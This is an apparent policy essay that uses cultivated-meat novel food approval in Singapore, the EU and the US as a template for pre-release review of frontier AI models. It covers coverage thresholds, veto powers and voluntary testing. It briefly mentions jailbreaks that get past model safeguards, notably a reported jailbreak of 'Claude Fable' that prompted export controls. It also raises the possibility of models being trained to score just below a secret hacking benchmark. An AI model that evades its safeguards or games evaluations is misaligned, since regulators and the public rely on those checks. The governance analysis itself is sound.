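# Novel food approval as a template for reviewing frontier AI before release

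## Cultivated meat, novel food law and the review of AI models

Cultivated meat, also called cultured or cell-cultivated meat, is meat grown from animal cells in vessels instead of taken from a slaughtered animal. Mark Post's team at Maastricht University presented the first cultivated beef burger, which cost $325,000, in 2013, and by the end of 2025 more than 140 companies were developing cultivated meat, seafood or ingredients for them, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026). Because no population had ever eaten such food, regulators in Singapore, the United States, Israel, Australia and New Zealand had to judge its safety before it went on sale, which they do not do for most food.

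Governments face a similar question about whether someone outside the company that builds a powerful AI model should examine it before release, and what should happen if the examiner finds a problem. Cultivated meat is a useful comparison because the reviews are recent, the regulators have published much of the paperwork, and they started without a settled method, as AI reviewers have. Aleph Farms, an Israeli producer of cultivated beef, applied for approval in Singapore in 2022 and had to generate extra data while the rules were still changing, its marketing head recalled in FoodNavigator's *Cultivated beef steak set for global expansion after historic approval* (2026).

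### How cultivated meat is made

The five steps below combine two sources. *Human Food Made with Cultured Animal Cells* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outlines the process in general terms. *SFA List of Approved Novel Foods* (2026), from the Singapore Food Agency (SFA), briefly describes each product the agency has approved.

1. The producer takes a small sample of cells from an animal, which need not hurt or kill it, or from a fertilised egg. The quail and duck cells on Singapore's list come from embryos.
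2. From the sample the producer establishes a cell line, a population of cells that will keep dividing. Most animal cells stop after a limited number of divisions, so the producer screens for cells that carry on, or induces them to. The US firm Eat Just lists this "immortalization" as a stage in making its chicken.
3. The producer freezes many vials of these cells as a cell bank, a stock of characterised cells from which every production batch starts. For the French firm Vital Meat, the bank is the first of twelve critical control points, the places in the process where a producer checks for a danger and stops it.
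4. The cells multiply in a liquid called the growth medium, which contains sugars, amino acids, vitamins and minerals, and which staff move into larger and larger vessels. The Australian firm Vow goes from flasks to stirred tanks of up to 20,000 litres. The FDA then describes a maturing stage, in which the producer adds growth factors or surfaces to cling to, so that the cells turn into muscle, fat or connective tissue.
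5. The producer harvests the cells, separates them from the medium, and usually washes and freezes them. After that, ordinary food processing takes over.

The maturing stage deserves some caution, because Singapore's descriptions of its six approved cultivated meats do not mention it. In them, the cells go from growth to harvest. The product is usually a mass of cells that the producer combines with other ingredients. Aleph Farms' steak, for example, will be 10% to 20% cultivated beef on a plant-protein base.

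### The problem for food law

Food law mostly acts after sale. It sets general duties and contaminant limits, leaves producers to meet them, and relies on inspectors to take samples and order recalls when something goes wrong. This works fairly well for chicken because people have eaten it for thousands of years and know that the main danger is bacteria such as *Salmonella*, which cooking kills. Meat inspectors also examine the live animal and the carcass.

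Cultivated meat has no carcass to inspect, and some of its dangers are new. The cells could change over many generations in culture, and residues of the growth medium could stay in the food. Eat Just's first approved chicken grew in a medium containing foetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of unborn calves and had not been eaten in nuggets before. Contamination with gut bacteria is less of a risk because the cells grow in a steel tank. Eat Just reported far lower microbial counts than in conventional chicken after more than 20 production runs, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *World first* (2020). But inspectors have no experience of cultivated meat to draw on, and waiting for complaints is a poor way to detect an allergy or a slow harm that no eater would trace back to one meal.

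Several countries already had an answer in their novel food laws, which cover foods without a long enough record of being eaten (Singapore asks for twenty years of significant use). Unlike most foods, a novel food can be sold only after the firm has assembled evidence of its safety and a regulator's scientists have assessed that evidence. Since 28 November 2025 it has been an offence to supply a novel food in Singapore without this approval, under the rules in the Singapore Food Agency's *Overview of Pre-Market Approval Framework for Novel Food*. Under the agency's *Requirements for the Safety Assessment of Novel Foods and Novel Food Ingredients*, a seller must also keep to the manufacturing process, food categories and levels of use that the firm declared.

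"Levels of use" matter because food reviewers separate hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe that harm is at the actual exposure. Lead is a hazard in any food, and Singapore requires Vital Meat's chicken to contain less than 2 milligrams of it per kilogram. A 100-gram portion just under the limit would contain about 0.2 milligrams. Someone who eats that portion every day runs a larger risk than someone who eats it once, though the hazard is the same. When the SFA cleared Eat Just's chicken as an ingredient in nuggets, it accordingly described the chicken as safe "at the intended levels of use" in a statement to FoodNavigator-Asia (*‘Apply ASAP’: Singapore urges cell-based firms to apply early and prioritise safety*, 2021).

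The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards block the request, and whether the person asking could carry out the instructions. A food reviewer can estimate exposure by multiplying portion size by how often people eat the food, but an AI reviewer has no equally simple measure.

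### Decisions so far

The table gives the decisions on cultivated meat and seafood for human consumption. The Singapore dates come from the agency's list, and the US dates are those of the FDA's response letters in its *Inventory of Completed Pre-market Consultations for Human Food*, which listed five consultations as of May 2026.

| Date | Place | Food | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2020 | Singapore | Chicken | Eat Just |
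| 16 November 2022 | United States | Chicken | Upside Foods |
| 11 January 2023 | Singapore | Chicken, serum-free medium | Eat Just |
| 20 March 2023 | United States | Chicken | Good Meat (Eat Just's brand) |
| 2023 or 2024 | Israel | Beef | Aleph Farms |
| 22 March 2024 | Singapore | Quail | Vow |
| 7 March 2025 | United States | Pork fat | Mission Barns |
| 28 May 2025 | United States | Salmon | Wildtype |
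| 18 June 2025 | Australia and New Zealand | Quail | Vow |
| 24 July 2025 | United States | Chicken | Believer Meats |
| 17 October 2025 | Singapore | Chicken | Vital Meat |
| 10 April 2026 | Singapore | Duck | Suprême |
| 22 July 2026 | Singapore | Beef steak | Aleph Farms |

News reports date Aleph Farms' Singapore approval to August 2026, when the company announced it. The date of its Israeli approval is less certain. FoodNavigator puts the decision in 2023, while Catalysing Future Foods' *Policy & regulation*, an overview from the University of Auckland, gives 2024. The decision probably came just before the new year and the announcement just after.

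The US entries also represent a weaker form of review than the others. The FDA (2022) described its pre-market consultation with Upside Foods as voluntary and "not an approval process". The consultation ended when the agency had no further questions about the firm's safety conclusion. Upside still needed inspection by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which allowed it to start selling in 2023.

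Australia and New Zealand held the most public review. Their joint agency, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), received 40 submissions in its first round of consultation, according to its *Approval report* (2025), and then held a second round on draft standards. FSANZ concluded in *A1269 Cultured Quail as a Novel Food* that the quail raised no toxicological, nutritional or allergenic concerns and that the cell line was genetically stable.

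Europe is behind in approving cultivated meat. The European Union had approved none by February 2026, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Where countries stand on cultivated meat regulation in 2026*, although the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was working through its established procedure. In the United Kingdom, Aleph Farms has an application under review, and the Food Standards Agency (FSA) is developing its approach to human food through a trial programme with companies. British approvals so far cover only pet food. Meatly obtained one in 2024, and Ivy Farm Technologies obtained one for cultivated beef in November 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026).

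Approval has rarely led to much food on sale. Believer Meats closed in December 2025, five months after its FDA letter. Aleph Farms plans to reach Singapore restaurants in the first half of 2027. In the largest launch so far, Upside began supplying restaurants, corporate campuses and universities in California in November 2026 with a blend of cultivated chicken, soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. The company said its tanks can produce more than a million pounds of the blend a year, and that grocery stores would come "in the mid term" (Ataman 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). The average American eats roughly 100 pounds of chicken a year, so a million pounds would supply about ten thousand people. VegNews counted eight US menus with the product in *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*.

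Suzi Gerber, who heads an industry association, told FoodNavigator-USA that cost and scale explain most of this, and she does not blame the regulators. Singapore's government seems to agree about cost. It has dropped these proteins from its food strategy, and its environment minister cited production costs and weak consumer acceptance, according to Green Queen's *Singapore Food Agency Publishes List of Approved Novel Foods*.

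FoodNavigator found no study that shows harm from cultivated meat, but so few people have eaten so little of it that a moderate harm could easily have gone unnoticed. The approvals are therefore good evidence about how to set up and run a review of an unfamiliar product, but weak evidence that the review catches the problems it should.

### Frontier models and the search for a template

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on a user's behalf. A model stops being a frontier model when developers release better ones, even if it has not changed.

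Pre-deployment review is the examination of an AI model by someone outside the developer before its release. Reviewers typically get access to the model and test whether it would help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether people can get around its safeguards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such testing under agreements with developers. The term covers both reviewers who can stop a release and reviewers who can only write a report.

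People who want the stronger version tend to borrow from other industries, because AI has no long experience of review before sale. Other regulators have spent decades working out how much evidence to demand, how to handle trade secrets and what to do when a product changes. Drug approval is the usual model. In the United States, makers of new drugs have had to show since 1938 that their products are safe, and since 1962 that they work. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to license frontier models on this pattern. It uses the term "approval regulation" for the general type, which combines a required minimum of experiments with a government licence that depends on the results.

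Copying the novel food approval process directly would probably not suit AI, for four reasons. The regulated product is hard to define. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on many of the harms, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The risks may spread from one person to others. And several parties may share in building, adapting and supplying one model, so no single applicant is responsible for all of it.

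Novel food review avoids some features of drug approval that fit AI badly. A drug regulator weighs benefits against side effects for a stated disease, and a doctor usually prescribes the drug. A food regulator assesses only whether the food is safe, and people can then buy as much as they like without a doctor. Chatbots reach the public in much the same way. But food is no better a comparison than drugs on Carpenter and Ezell's third point. Unsafe food mostly harms the person who eats it, while someone who uses an AI model to write a computer virus harms strangers.

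There is little about food in the published debate on reviewing AI models, so any inference from cultivated meat to AI models is the author's own unless a source is named.

### A test for what transfers

Because AI models are plainly unlike cultivated meat, it is more useful to examine the food review one feature at a time than to ask whether the two are alike. A feature can transfer if the fact about food on which it relies also holds for AI models. Otherwise it fails, unless someone can change it to rely on something true of models.

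Novel food is reviewed just before sale, which is before nearly all exposure to it. A batch of food does nothing until someone eats it. Frozen cells are kept at −20 °C, and apart from a few tasters, hardly anybody meets the product before it reaches shops or restaurants. Aleph Farms applied in Singapore in September 2022 and received a decision in July 2026, and the wait put no diners at risk.

An AI model also does nothing until someone runs it, but developers run their models well before release. They use them inside the company to write code and carry out experiments, often with access to the company's own systems, a practice known as internal deployment. A model that damages those systems, or that a thief copies, can do harm with no customer involved. A review at release would therefore suit harms that need a member of the public, such as a customer who wants help with a poison, but it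 would come too late for harms that can start inside the company. The first time the developer puts the model to serious work corresponds to eating the food, so a review meant to cover those internal harms would have to come before then.

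## Which products must be reviewed

Whether a food must be reviewed depends mostly on how long people have been eating it. AI models have no such history, so legislators have used the size of the model and of the company, and the US government has added a secret test of hacking ability.

### How food law defines "novel"

In European Union law a food is novel if people in the Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and it belongs to at least one of ten listed categories. The categories include food from fungi or algae, food made of engineered nanomaterials, food from a new process that significantly changes its composition, and food from animal or plant cell culture. Cultivated meat meets both conditions, so nobody may sell it in the Union until the European Commission adds it to the list of authorised novel foods.

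The entries on that list are narrow. Monaco (2025), in *A perspective on the regulation of cultivated meat in the European Union*, gives the example of a food grown from apple cells that is authorised for only one apple variety. A producer who wanted to use another variety might need a new assessment.

Singapore treats a substance as novel unless people, there or elsewhere, have used it as food to a significant degree for at least 20 years. The Singapore Food Agency applies the same period to new production processes. Eat Just's chicken, which Singapore approved in 2020, could therefore stop being novel in 2040 if far more people eat it than do now. By contrast, the EU's date is fixed, so a food that became popular in Europe in 1999 remains novel until the Commission authorises it. Israel also has a fixed date, 19 February 2006, when its first novel food rules came into force, according to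 Food for Future.

The two systems also treat foreign experience differently. A fruit that people in Peru have eaten for centuries would not be novel in Singapore, but it would be in the EU if Europeans had not eaten it before 1997. The EU does have a shorter procedure for traditional foods that many people in at least one non-EU country have eaten as part of their customary diet for 25 years or more. The seller notifies the Commission and avoids a full assessment unless a member state or EFSA raises a reasoned safety objection within four months.

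In the EU, a firm must itself check whether its food is novel, and if it is unsure it must consult the member state where it plans to sell first. *Guidelines for CM/CSF Regulatory Framework* (Escajedo San-Epifanio, Ibáñez Pérez-Zamacona and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer is not always a plain yes or no. Firms and authorities therefore work through a decision tree and a detailed questionnaire. The Commission can also decide the status of a particular food itself.

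### What counts as a history of safe use

A firm that wants to show its food is not novel needs evidence that people have eaten it in the past. The SFA looks at how many years people have eaten the food, how much they ate, on what occasions, and whether the general population or only a small group ate it. It also wants evidence that nobody came to harm from the food during that time. Evidence can come from cookbooks, histories of food culture, patents, scientific papers, or affidavits from two or more independent and reputable authorities.

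The SFA does not accept use as a medicine, or short-term exposure such as ceremonial or famine use, as sufficient proof. This is probably because such use provides little evidence of what happens when healthy people, children and pregnant women eat the food several times a week for decades. A patient may take a herb in small doses for two weeks, and guests may eat a wedding dish once a year. In a famine, people eat whatever they can find for some months and may fall ill for many other reasons, so nobody would notice a moderate harm from one plant.

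### The same cells under different laws

Novel food law does not cover every new food. The EU at first treated genetically modified food as a kind of novel food, which caused friction among member states, and in 2003 it created a separate procedure. Under that procedure, EFSA assesses risks to animals and the environment as well as to people, and producers must follow special rules on labelling and traceability. Escajedo San-Epifanio and colleagues conclude that this procedure applies to cultivated meat that contains or consists of genetically modified organisms, including those made with newer gene-editing methods.

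Suppose two firms each grow chicken cells that keep dividing. One firm found a line in which this ability arose by chance, and the other inserted a gene to produce it. The resulting nuggets could be indistinguishable to diners, yet the EU would review the first as a novel food and the second as a genetically modified one. The UK has kept both routes. The Food Standards Agency expects to assess most applications as novel foods and tells firms that have used genetic modification to contact it (*Cell-cultivated products*). Israel's definition of novel food, by contrast, includes genetically modified organisms.

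The review a product must pass also depends on who will eat it. The UK's Animal and Plant Health Agency cleared Meatly's chicken in 2024 for pet food only, under the rules for animal by-products, according to the BBC's *Lab-grown meat set to be sold in UK pet food*. Cultivated X reports that the Good Food Institute Europe, which promotes alternative proteins, describes that process as quicker and less stringent than the one for human food, in which FSA analysts assess the product and an independent committee and a health minister must sign it off. Meatly still had to show, among other things, that its chicken was free of bacteria, viruses and heavy metals.

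West (2026) reports in *UK start-up secures approval to supply lab-grown Wagyu to pet food market* that Ivy Farm, which obtained its pet food clearance in November 2026, still hopes for permission to sell its beef to people. The EU is even more relaxed. It has registered the firm BioCraft to sell cell-cultured ingredients to pet food makers, and IFT notes that these ingredients need no approval before sale.

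A lighter review for pet food makes some sense because people rarely eat it. The genetic modification rule has a weaker link to risk. It depends on how the food is produced, and a producer who finds one procedure too slow can avoid it by choosing a different cell line.

### Deciding for yourself that an ingredient is safe

The United States has no general novel food law. Since 1958, firms have needed the FDA's approval before using a new food additive, but the legal definition of an additive excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. Without some exemption of this kind, the FDA would have had to approve ingredients such as salt and vinegar. The experts can rely on scientific evidence or, for substances used in food before 1958, on common use.

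Controversially, a firm may decide for itself that a substance is GRAS and start selling it without telling the FDA. It can choose to notify the agency, which may reply that it has no questions. According to JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, complained at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 that the rule treats any new chemical "as innocent until proven guilty". It is also odd to call a substance's safety "generally" recognized when only the firm and the experts it hired may know that the substance is in the food.

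A long history of use does not guarantee that a food is safe. Food makers used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, for most of the twentieth century before the FDA decided in 2015 that the oils were no longer generally recognized as safe.

In defence of the old rule, the FDA long held that compulsory notices would take too many resources, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026). Unsafe ingredients also remain illegal under the exemption. If a firm wrongly judges an ingredient safe, the FDA can act against the product, but only after it learns that the ingredient exists.

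In August 2026 the FDA reversed its position with a proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), that would require a notice for human and animal food substances that firms claim to be GRAS. The public can comment on it until 9 December 2026. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) explains that one of the seven exceptions would cover substances that already have a "no questions" letter for the same use. Firms that already sell a substance on their own judgement could use a simpler form for one year, which would not require them to send the safety data at the outset.

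Mandatory notices would end the secrecy but still let firms judge safety for themselves. Firms could keep selling before they submit a notice and while the FDA reads it, according to *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The briefing also predicts a serious court challenge. Some critics argue that Congress never gave the FDA the power to demand notices. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026) says the rule would take effect 60 days after the final version is published, and firms would then have another 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA finished the rule in January 2027, firms would not have to submit notices before the autumn of 2028.

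Cultivated meat has reached the US market through a pre-market consultation rather than a GRAS notice. In the consultation, the FDA looks at the cells and at how the firm obtains, grows and harvests them. The two procedures are easy to confuse because the FDA runs both, both have been voluntary, and both can end with the agency writing to the firm that it has no questions. The August proposal deals only with GRAS notices.

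### Which AI models the laws cover

The main test in AI law is how much computation went into training a model, counted in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 (AlgeriaTech, *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, 2026). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

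California also considers company size, applying its fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law has definitions and thresholds close to those of the other two, and Anintent reports the same revenue figure for it. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

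Politics partly explains the agreement among the states. California's governor vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, observes that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Coverage is also not quite settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

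Training computation has one advantage as a test: a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is a crude measure of danger, as tank volume would be if the SFA used it to decide which cultivated meat to review. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it once covered. A company that wants to avoid the law can also stay just below the threshold.

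The revenue test is less closely tied to the hazard. It is meant to spare small firms the paperwork, and few companies with little revenue can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. But a new laboratory funded by investors could train such a model and escape most of the duties. Novel food law has no such exemption, so a start-up needs the same approval as a multinational.

The US government took another approach in an executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyberattack and defence abilities, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose whether to ask the government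 if their model qualifies and, if it does, whether to give officials early access.

A benchmark is a more direct measure of the hazard than computation, because it tests what the model can do. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the line, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which skills worry the US government. But secrecy also means that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check afterwards whether a released model should have been. The benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus.

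### What AI law can copy

A rule that anything new needs review works for food because people have long eaten nearly everything in a supermarket, so the rule picks out the few exceptions. The same rule would be easy to write into an AI law, but it would not narrow down which models to review, because no frontier model has been in use for decades. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would pass Singapore's 20-year test in 2042, but the models behind it change so often that no single one will ever be in use that long. Taken literally, a novelty rule would require review of every model, including a student's weekend project. A law could exempt models that closely resemble ones already in use, but comparing models is much harder than counting years of use.

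AI law therefore needs some measure of hazard to decide which models must be reviewed before release. The computation threshold is adequate as a first filter because it is easy to apply and available early, provided that regulators can also include a smaller model based on its test results, as the Commission can under the AI Act. The revenue test is hard to justify as a condition for reviewing a model's dangers, though it may be useful for sparing small firms other paperwork.

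The SFA's refusal to count medicinal and famine use is more useful to AI reviewers than the 20-year rule. Past use is evidence of safety only if it resembles the use the seller now proposes. If millions of people had chatted with a model for a year without any disaster, that would be weak evidence that the same model is safe with access to bank accounts and the freedom to act for hours without supervision. Six weeks of trials with selected business partners would be weak evidence that it is safe when members of the public try to misuse it.

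Companies can exempt themselves from review in both fields, though some versions of this loophole are worse than others. An EU food firm decides only whether its product is new, and if it gets this wrong, the product is on sale illegally. A US firm that relies on GRAS decides whether its product is safe, and doesn't have to tell anyone. The June order is closer to GRAS, since a developer finds out whether its model is covered only if it asks the government. The state laws make coverage compulsory, but developers work out for themselves whether they meet the criteria. The AI Act handles this better, because a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission, and must persuade the Commission if it wants an exemption.

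A small change modeled on the FDA's proposal could fix the American rules. They could require any developer whose training run passes some lower threshold, say 10^25 operations, to file a short notice with the amount of computation, the main test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the model is not covered. The government could run the classified benchmark on any model it had doubts about. The objection about resources is much weaker here than for food, since only a few dozen companies in the world train models of that size. A developer could lie about the computation, but large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

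It would be a mistake to copy the part of the FDA's proposal that would let firms sell an ingredient while the agency reads the notice. If the FDA objects after a month, the firm can stop using the ingredient and recall what is left on the shelves. A company that runs its model on its own computers can likewise switch it off. But a developer that has published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, cannot get the copies back, so the notice for such a model would have to come early enough for someone to read it before release.

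## Whether review can stop a product

Requiring firms to submit a product for review does not settle who makes the final decision or what a firm may do if the reviewers have concerns. In Singapore, an agency can refuse permission. In the European Union, member states vote after scientists report. The United States offers firms a voluntary consultation on cultivated meat. On paper, American review of AI models closely resembles that consultation, but in 2026 the government also found a much less orderly way to stop a model.

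### Approval by an agency and approval by vote

In Singapore, the SFA both assesses the evidence and makes the decision, and if it asks for another study, the firm has to wait. This is approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Their definition excludes laws that require tests but leave the decision to the firm, and permits that depend only on a fee or a form.

The EU separates the safety assessment of a novel food from the decision to authorise it. A firm applies to the European Commission, which asks EFSA for a scientific opinion on whether the food is safe under the proposed conditions of use. The Commission then drafts a legal act that would add the food to the authorised list and submits it to a committee of officials from the member states. The draft passes if at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the Union's population, vote for it. Without that majority, the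 Commission cannot adopt the draft, though it can amend it or go to an appeal committee.

The Commission and the states may consider more than safety. The EU's novel food regulation of 2015 rules out foods that would mislead consumers, or that would replace a familiar food and leave people worse nourished. It also allows the Commission to weigh "other legitimate factors", which in EU food law can include social, economic, ethical and environmental concerns. Italy banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2023, so it is unlikely to vote to approve such a product even if EFSA's opinion is favourable. States with a little over 35% of the population between them can keep any draft from getting a majority.

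A firm with a safe product can therefore be refused approval for reasons unrelated to safety. But EFSA publishes its opinion, so if governments turn down a food that EFSA found safe, everyone can see that they had some other reason.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, argues for a similar split for AI, in which researchers inform the decision but the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks society should accept. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, would have roughly EFSA's role. At present it can test and advise, but if it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, no minister has the power to halt the release.

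### Why American firms volunteer

The FDA ended its consultation with Upside Foods by saying it had no further questions "at this time" about the company's conclusion that its chicken was safe. That wording left the safety conclusion to Upside and let the agency raise more questions later. The FDA also published its letter, a scientific memo explaining its evaluation, and Upside's own safety assessment.

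Upside volunteered for the consultation partly because cultivated meat must by law meet the same safety requirements as any other food. If a firm skipped the consultation and the FDA later decided that its chicken was unsafe, the agency could seize the stock or go to court. The FDA's letter gives no immunity from such action, but an agency that has read the safety case and raised no objection is unlikely to act against the firm a month later on the same facts.

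Private lawsuits probably push firms the same way. If a diner falls ill and sues, a firm that gave the FDA all its data can show that it took care, while a firm that avoided the FDA will have to explain why. Restaurants, distributors and insurers share some of the legal risk, so they have good reason to ask for the FDA's letter before they handle or insure the product.

Meat and poultry must also pass USDA inspection, and in practice the USDA expects the FDA consultation to come first. The FDA alone oversees cultivated seafood, so Wildtype needed no USDA grant of inspection for its salmon, yet it still consulted the FDA. This is only one firm, but it suggests that fear of lawsuits, nervous buyers and the FDA's ordinary powers can be enough to make a company consult.

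Carpenter and Ezell describe another motive among drug companies. New products earn these companies more profit than old ones, so even a rich company wants a good reputation with the regulator that will judge its next drug. Eat Just and Upside are in the same position, because neither expects its first chicken product to sustain the business.

### What AI developers must do before release

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their powerful models. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that these rest on Biden-era agreements that officials renegotiated under Trump. CAISI evaluates models before release under the new agreements, but it has no power to block their release.

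The executive order of 2 June 2026 added the classified benchmark for covered frontier models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the developer of a model that qualifies may give officials access for up to 30 days before release, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. The government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The order imposes no licence, compulsory test or veto, and the developer still decides when to release.

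Thirty days of early access can be useful even without a veto. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a hospital group or a bank that has it a month before criminals do can find and repair some of the flaws in its own systems. Early access to a new food has no similar benefit. The order is therefore partly a warning system, and it can do some good even if every release goes ahead on schedule.

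The White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, and only a select group of companies knows what is in it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about not being told what it contains (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The FDA's letters about cultivated meat are public, but a small AI developer cannot read the rules for its own product.

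The White House later backed closer outside scrutiny in an Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators with employee-like access. The accord did not make review a legal condition of release, and in early December Amodei was still trying to persuade Congress to legislate.

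Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A signatory to its safety chapter must set out in advance which levels of risk it will not accept. It must test each new model against them, usually with independent evaluators, and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due before the model goes on the European market, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can tell them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

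California's SB 53 relies on publicity, requiring a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Like the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 does not make a developer wait for an official's permission.

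| Arrangement | Must the firm take part? | Who decides on sale or release? | If reviewers object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, novel food | Yes | Singapore Food Agency | Sale remains illegal |
| EU, novel food | Yes | Commission and member states | Governments usually refuse, and sale remains illegal |
| US, cultivated meat | Not in the FDA consultation | The firm, after USDA inspection for meat and poultry | No FDA letter, and possible action against unsafe food |
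| EU, AI Act | Yes | The developer | Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, by publishing a report | The developer | No official reviews the model before release |
| US, order of June 2026 | No | The developer | The order provides no sanction |

By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, only Singapore's and the EU's food procedures count as approval regulation. The AI Act is fairly similar to the consultation with Upside. In both, a regulator reads the firm's safety case, does not formally approve the product, and keeps the power to act later. The AI Act is stricter because developers must submit the report.

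### The Claude Fable episode

The last row of the table describes the text of the order. Soon after it took effect, the government stopped a model anyway.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes AI licensing, has described the episode in detail. Anthropic says it tested Claude Fable with government officials, who assured it the model was safe. The company then decided to expand access to Fable and a related model, Mythos. Another private company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. These barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models.

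Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone. It negotiated in private with the White House, which lifted the controls. Fable returned to the public some weeks after the shutdown, with new safeguards that limit what it can do and more often pass requests to a weaker model. In the same period, OpenAI delayed its rollout of ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

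Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an open one. An agency with a statutory veto would have to publish its reasons, let the company and outside scientists challenge them, and keep to the powers Congress gave it. In Fable's case, the justification rested on verbal evidence, with no expert report. The public learned of the jailbreak claim from the press. Nobody outside the talks knows what made the model too dangerous in one month and acceptable in another. The government had also given no sign beforehand that it might use export controls this way.

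These criticisms of the procedure seem right. Cato also concludes that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but its own account doesn't support that very well. Anthropic says it took part in the tests, and the government stopped its model anyway. A more worrying reading is that taking part gave Anthropic no protection. An FDA letter is valuable because the agency rarely changes its mind without new facts. If officials can clear a model and then block it because of a competitor's or customer's report, developers gain much less from cooperating.

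The government still has a reasonable case, because a jailbreak is new evidence. WilmerHale notes that the latest models from leading US companies can reportedly find and exploit software flaws at speeds not seen before, and a model with that ability is only as safe as the safeguards around it. If the safeguards had failed, each day of access would have helped attackers, and a published explanation might have shown them how to get past the safeguards. Under such pressure a government will use whatever power it has. Food agencies also order recalls before disputes over the evidence are settled.

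Even so, the export controls fitted the danger badly, because they didn't restrict American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works equally well. The White House probably chose them because it could use them immediately and had disclaimed in June any power designed for the purpose. With a recall power for AI models, like the FDA's for food, it could have ordered what it presumably wanted, a halt until Anthropic fixed the safeguards.

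### The dispute over licensing

Carpenter and Ezell stress that the regulator's veto makes testing happen, an argument for approval regulation that has little to do with catching dangerous products at the last moment. A regulator can write detailed rules for tests because a company needs the results in order to sell, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Much of this effort stops once the regulator no longer has a veto. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had promised 85 further studies after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. AI companies make many promises in their published safety policies, and a regulator with no veto is in the same position as the FDA after approval.

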